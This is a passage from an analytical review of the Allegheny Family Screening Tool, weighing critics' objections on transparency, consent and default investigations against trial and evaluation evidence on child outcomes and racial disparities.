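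There is no sign that it ever published a finding. In April 2026 Wexler wrote for NCCPR (2026) that he had "no idea" whether the investigation was continuing and doubted that it was. He also reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the Hackneys' lawsuit, a ruling that only allows the case to go forward.

### Whether the safeguards work

Critics also argue that the county has not lived up to the safeguards that Putnam-Hornstein and her colleagues cite in the tool's defense. In 2018 Eubanks credited the county with publishing the tool's variables but complained that the county and the developers had refused her request for the weights. Without the weights, an outsider can't tell whether a given record raises or lowers a score.

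The county later relented, at least for researchers, and gave the audit team the weights for the first two versions and for the one in use in 2021. The 2019 method report by Vaithianathan and colleagues also has an appendix on the weighted variables in the second version. Still, Wexler told the ABA Journal in late 2023 that agencies would list their variables but "don't tell you how much each data point weighs." Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan told the Associated Press that their work is transparent and that they publish the data fields and methods for every model in full use, though Eubanks had asked for more than a list of fields.

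Public ownership has proved a weaker safeguard elsewhere. A spokeswoman for Larimer County, Colorado, told the Associated Press that the county did not know the variables or weights in its own tool because they were part of the developers' code. An agency without that information can't explain the model to a parent or check a disputed score, even if it owns the software.

Allegheny parents can't do much with the weights anyway, because the county won't tell them their score. Frank recalled that when a judge demanded one family's score, the county resisted, saying it did not want to influence the case. Keeping scores out of court also stops parents from challenging them. Officials in Douglas County, Colorado, by contrast, said they would give families their scores on request, and a Larimer County manager called it "unethical not to share the score."

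Families don't consent to the use of their records either, which Wexler has criticized for years. The county has dismissed consent as irrelevant to the AFST, but its Hello Baby program, which uses a different model to score newborns, lets parents opt out. In NCCPR's *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022), Wexler argues that the opt-out is inadequate because parents must act within days of a birth. An opt-out makes less sense at a hotline, since a parent who was harming a child could use it to hide earlier referrals. That risk is a good reason not to require consent, but it doesn't justify keeping families uninformed.

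The argument over defaults is partly about words. Eubanks had written that a high enough score automatically triggers an investigation, and the county called this false because a supervisor can stop it. Eubanks answered that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless someone intervenes. Putnam-Hornstein told the ABA Journal that the tool is "advisory only," but Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022) more accurately describe the highest-scoring referrals as "defaulted" to investigation in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*.

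The default's effect depends on whether staff follow it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to fit a score. The county's figures also show frequent overrides. Eubanks cites the county's statement that staff screened out 30 percent of the highest-risk cases as a sign that the model is often wrong. But nobody investigated those families, so the supervisors may have been wrong instead.

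Wexler objects to the ethics review because one of its two reviewers was a faculty colleague of an AFST designer and had written papers with her. Dare's earlier work with the developers on the New Zealand model supports this objection, and "independent" was a poor word for the county to use. Wexler also suggests that reviewers of Putnam-Hornstein's models are generally predisposed to favor them, but by his own account both Hello Baby reviewers raised concerns. Michael Veale of University College London warned that agencies might later put the scores to other uses and proposed a legally binding limit. Deborah Daro, whom Wexler calls an "ideological soulmate" of Putnam-Hornstein, warned that a high-risk label could make home visitors quicker to report a family. Ties to the developers don't make Dare and Gambrill's reasoning wrong, but the county needed a reviewer without such ties.

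### Questionnaires and withdrawals

Rittenhouse and colleagues call human decision-making "the relevant counterfactual" for the AFST. That is reasonable in Allegheny County, where the tool replaced unaided judgment, but less so for the many agencies that already use structured assessment tools. These questionnaires provide some of the consistency that Putnam-Hornstein wants from a model, and a parent's lawyer can at least read the questions. But the answers still depend on the worker, who may adjust them to fit a decision already made.

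Evident Change, the nonprofit that supplies the Structured Decision Making tools, takes a conciliatory position. Hanusa (2026), in *FYI*, announced a paper by its research director, Erin Espinosa, on what predictive models do well, where they fall short and how they and Evident Change's tools can complement each other. Evident Change has an interest in agencies keeping its questionnaires, much as the AFST's developers have an interest in models. Still, Putnam-Hornstein took much the same view in the 2017 review she co-wrote.

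A questionnaire might not solve the disability problem. Putnam-Hornstein, who co-wrote a 2022 review of the evidence on risk assessment tools in child protection, says that manual tools also include questions about mental health and substance use. A fair test would compare an agency's existing questionnaire, a model, and the two together on the same referrals.

Some governments have dropped predictive tools. Illinois did so partly because of its vendors' secrecy. Oregon stopped using its screening tool in June 2022, citing equity concerns, two months after the Associated Press published its first investigation. The AFST had inspired Oregon's tool, but the state's version used a child's race as a predictor and then applied a statistical correction for fairness, so its withdrawal is weak evidence of how a model without race performs.

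California spent $195,273 exploring a model that Putnam-Hornstein's team developed, then stopped over concerns about racial equity. New Zealand had earlier scrapped a plan to test a model by Vaithianathan and colleagues after the responsible minister objected that children were "not lab rats." Vaithianathan told the Associated Press that agencies should listen to critics and make such decisions themselves.

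## What trials and evaluations have found

### Scores and hospital visits

In a 2020 *JAMA Pediatrics* paper, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues found that children with high AFST scores had more hospital visits for injuries than children with low scores. This is evidence against the critics' claim that the AFST predicts what agencies and courts will do, not what will happen to a child. However, hospital records allow only a partial test of that claim, and the evidence comes from the tool's designers.

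In *Better Together?* (2026), the economists Grimon and Mills found the same pattern with a similar model in one of Colorado's largest counties. They used statewide hospital records that the model's developers never had. They looked at children whose screeners could not see a score, so the score could not have influenced what happened to them. Hospital visits of the kinds doctors associate with maltreatment rose steadily with the score, and the pattern held within racial and income groups. A score that measured only poverty would not be expected to separate higher-risk from lower-risk children among poor families.

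However, the Colorado model leaves out disability and gets most of its predictive power from families' past contact with child protection, so the result can't show that the AFST needs Allegheny's jail or behavioral health records.

### How screeners use the score

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers study whether screeners notice incorrect scores. While the first version of the tool was in use, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done, using 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017. None of the three designed the tool, but Chouldechova had written two papers with Putnam-Hornstein.

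Staff responded to the tool by changing which referrals they screened in, though the overall share stayed at about 45 percent. They screened in 71 percent of referrals whose correct score called for a "mandatory" investigation, up from 58 percent before the launch. The share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63 to 56 percent.

Staff also didn't rely on the score alone. They screened in 66 percent of all referrals that the software flagged as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others.

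The 57 percent figure is only mildly reassuring, since more than half of the families flagged by mistake were still investigated. Some of those investigations may have been reasonable, because most of the scoring errors were small. Staff could also still see the correct records and had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired after the launch would catch as many mistakes.

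The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince to evaluate the first version independently. They used an interrupted time series, which compares results after the launch with a projection of the earlier trend. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that this method is less robust than a randomized trial. According to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, the evaluators found that accuracy improved for children whom staff screened in and may have fallen slightly for those they screened out.

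In Douglas County, Colorado, the score had little influence. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, none of whom helped build the county's tool, studied transcripts of team meetings about 207 referrals. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a score, and told those teams to discuss each referral before looking at its score. Caseworkers called middling scores "useless." When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, often by saying that the model gave too much weight to old history or, correctly, that it didn't use the current allegation.

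The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. A sample of 207 could easily miss a modest effect, and the recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction. In the larger trial that produced the recordings, staff with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals. Douglas County also lacked an equivalent of Allegheny's high-risk protocol, which makes a high score harder to ignore.

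Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, report small effects in an unnamed western county. Vaithianathan helped design the AFST, so she is not a disinterested evaluator. The county introduced its model in December 2021, but because of a technical limit, only morning teams could see scores. When teams could see scores, they screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of those they did screen in to a less intrusive assessment. Their handling of high-risk referrals did not clearly change. The effects faded even though staff consulted the tool more often over time.

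This design has weaknesses. The data cover about 130,000 child-referrals from 2020 to 2023, but the main regressions use only 6,845. Unreliable timestamps made it impossible to separate morning from afternoon meetings before the launch and check whether the two already differed. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both. In the strictest version of the analysis, the effect on low-risk referrals is significant only at the 10 percent level.

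The best evidence on consistency comes from Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues identified 29 screeners who had each handled at least 20 referrals before the launch and 20 after, then calculated each screener's racial gap. The variance of those gaps was 4.7 times as large before the launch as after. Screeners therefore became more alike in how they treated Black and White families, which is part of what Putnam-Hornstein promised. This finding doesn't show that two screeners would now make the same decision about the same referral. Testing that would require giving several screeners identical referrals, with and without the score.

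### Outcomes for children

The strongest test of whether children fare better is Grimon and Mills's randomized trial, which ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children. Screening teams could see scores for some households and not for others, and each household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Teams did not have to consult the score, but meeting notes show that they did in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

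Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children. The p-value was 0.068, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time. The main result was a drop of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046) in a "harm index" that combines six kinds of hospital visit, including emergencies, injuries, exposure to drugs or alcohol, and maltreatment confirmed by a doctor.

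The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. When they counted separate visits of these kinds, the fall was 13 percent, with a p-value of 0.100. But all six measures moved in the right direction, and overall hospital use did not change significantly, so families do not seem to have simply stopped seeking care. The trial makes it likely that the tool prevented some harm, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

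The trial is part of a research program led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. Vaithianathan's center built the tool and supplied the scores and group assignments. The hospital data came from the state's hospital association, so it is harder for anyone with a stake in the tool to influence the outcomes.

The benefit seems to have come from teams choosing better among families with similar scores. Surprisingly, teams that saw the scores didn't investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. The meeting notes suggest that a quick summary of a family's past left teams more time to consider what had changed at home. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring investigations above a certain score would probably have produced worse results than leaving the choice to the teams.

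This supports Putnam-Hornstein's condition that people make the decisions, but it is less encouraging for the default in Allegheny's high-risk protocol. In the Colorado county, groups of about five people discussed each referral, so a default might work differently where one screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor reviews it.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months. None of the three researchers designed the AFST. The trial gave scores to investigation supervisors, not hotline screeners, so it is closer to Putnam-Hornstein's Los Angeles project than to the AFST. Supervisors who saw scores placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. Little changed for lower-risk children, and there were fewer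 later referrals.

Fewer referrals may mean safer children, but some of the fall could come from the extra foster care placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that callers might report. Repeat referrals are also a doubtful measure of harm. In the Colorado trial, hospital visits fell without a clear change in repeat referrals.

The additional placements help children only if those children needed to leave home. If the Northampton model predicts removal, as the AFST does, the placements are also an example of the feedback loop that Allegheny tries to prevent by using scores only at the hotline.

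### The racial gap

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared screeners' actual decisions using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) with a simulation in which decisions followed the score alone. The racial gap in screening was 20 percentage points in the simulation and 9 points in the real decisions. The researchers concluded that workers were correcting for the tool's disparities. They repeated the work after the county supplied updated data, and their main finding held in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

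Rittenhouse and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about the tool by comparing 79,725 neglect referrals from before and after its launch. Before the launch, staff screened in 109 more referrals per 1,000 involving Black children than per 1,000 involving White children. After the launch, this gap fell by 33 (95 percent confidence interval, about 19 to 48).

| Racial gap per 1,000 referrals | Before the AFST | Estimated change |
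|---|---:|---:|
| Screened in, all referrals | 109 | −33 |
| Screened in, comparing similar referrals with the same score | 64 | −31 |
| Screened in, scores from 18 to 20 | 92 | −60 |
| Child removed within three months, before and after the launch | 37 | −19 |
| Child removed within three months, using abuse referrals as a control group | 35 | −17 |

The two findings are compatible because the research teams asked different questions. The Carnegie Mellon team asked what would happen if the score replaced the screeners, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues asked what happened when screeners began to use a score. Together, the results suggest that the gap is widest with the score alone, narrower with unaided judgment, and narrowest when screeners use the score.

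This ordering makes sense. Black households are more likely to score high, as the ACLU audit also found, so a rule that treats equal scores equally still leads to a higher investigation rate for Black families. But before the launch, screeners were also more likely to investigate Black families than White families with the same score. A tool can reduce the disparity between families with the same score without removing the disparity that comes from higher scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the simulation as "purely theoretical," since the county never meant the AFST to be used alone. The simulation is still a useful warning to any agency thinking of screening by score alone.

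The gap between Black and White families narrowed mainly because staff screened in fewer Black families for investigation. In the simplest version of the estimate, staff screened in about 40 fewer per 1,000 referrals involving Black children and 7 fewer per 1,000 involving White children.

The overall gap in screening dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then partly returned. The reduction persisted only among the highest scores, which suggests that the high-risk protocol caused much of it. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that a tool without such a default may have different effects.

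Removals are harder to interpret because other changes in the county could have affected them. The researchers therefore used abuse referrals, where the score plays no part, as a control group. With this control, the estimated removal gap fell by 1.7 percentage points, nearly half of the original gap. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 0.1. A simple before-and-after comparison gives a similar and much more precise figure, but it can't rule out other causes.

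The 2019 evaluation found no large or consistent racial effect, but its follow-up period of only 17 months gave it limited power to detect one. A change in the gap between two groups is also harder to detect than a change in an overall rate, because it combines the uncertainty in both groups' rates. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who also studied roughly the first 17 months, saw screening rates fall slightly for Black children and rise slightly for White children, and concluded that the tool had not significantly changed disparities. These early results don't contradict the later study, which had almost ten years of referrals.

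There is less evidence from other places. The Northampton trial found no sign that scores widened racial disparities. In Grimon and Mills's trial, access to scores sharply reduced investigations of Black children with below-average scores, but only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, and some of the groups they compared had as few as 23. Their simulations, like the Carnegie Mellon study, showed that using the score alone would do worse, in this case by increasing investigations of Hispanic and low-income families.

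Haim and Vaithianathan cite a study of 121 counties that found smaller racial gaps but possibly more interventions in low-income families. The study examined predictive models used during investigations, so it is weak evidence about hotline screening.

### Removal as a measure of mistakes

A smaller gap isn't an improvement if it leaves more children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated how often screeners made mistakes. They counted a case as missed when staff screened out a referral and a child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 15 to 12 per 1,000 referrals for White children and from 30 to 27 for Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues stress that the relative fall was larger for White children (22 percent, against 11 percent for Black children), but the absolute fall was almost the same for both groups.

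A referral counted as a false alarm if staff screened it in and no child entered foster care within six months. False alarms fell by about 4 percent in both groups but rose among the highest-scoring referrals, where the high-risk protocol led to more investigations.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is built to predict whether a child will be removed from home. If it directs investigators toward families that are likely to lose a child, fewer removals will follow calls that were screened out, and the tool will look more accurate whether or not the removals were justified. An investigation that led to the removal of a child who had been safe at home would also count as a success by this measure.

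Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that courts and caseworkers make biased or mistaken removals, but argue that the AFST probably didn't change how often this happens, so comparing the periods before and after its launch is still informative. This is a fair response to the claim that bias in removals accounts for the whole improvement, but it doesn't address removals that happened only because the tool prompted an investigation.

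The study also used a measure of false alarms that doesn't depend on removal: investigations that substantiated no allegation. These fell by 18 percent for both Black and White children, but rose among the abuse referrals that the tool doesn't affect. This is better evidence that staff were choosing more wisely, but investigators decide what to substantiate, so the measure still comes from within the agency. The study has no hospital records or other outcomes from outside the child protection system.

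Its data also stop in September 2019, so they include only three months of Version 3 and end just before the county widened the low-risk protocol. They therefore can't show how the current rules affect the families the software recommends screening out.
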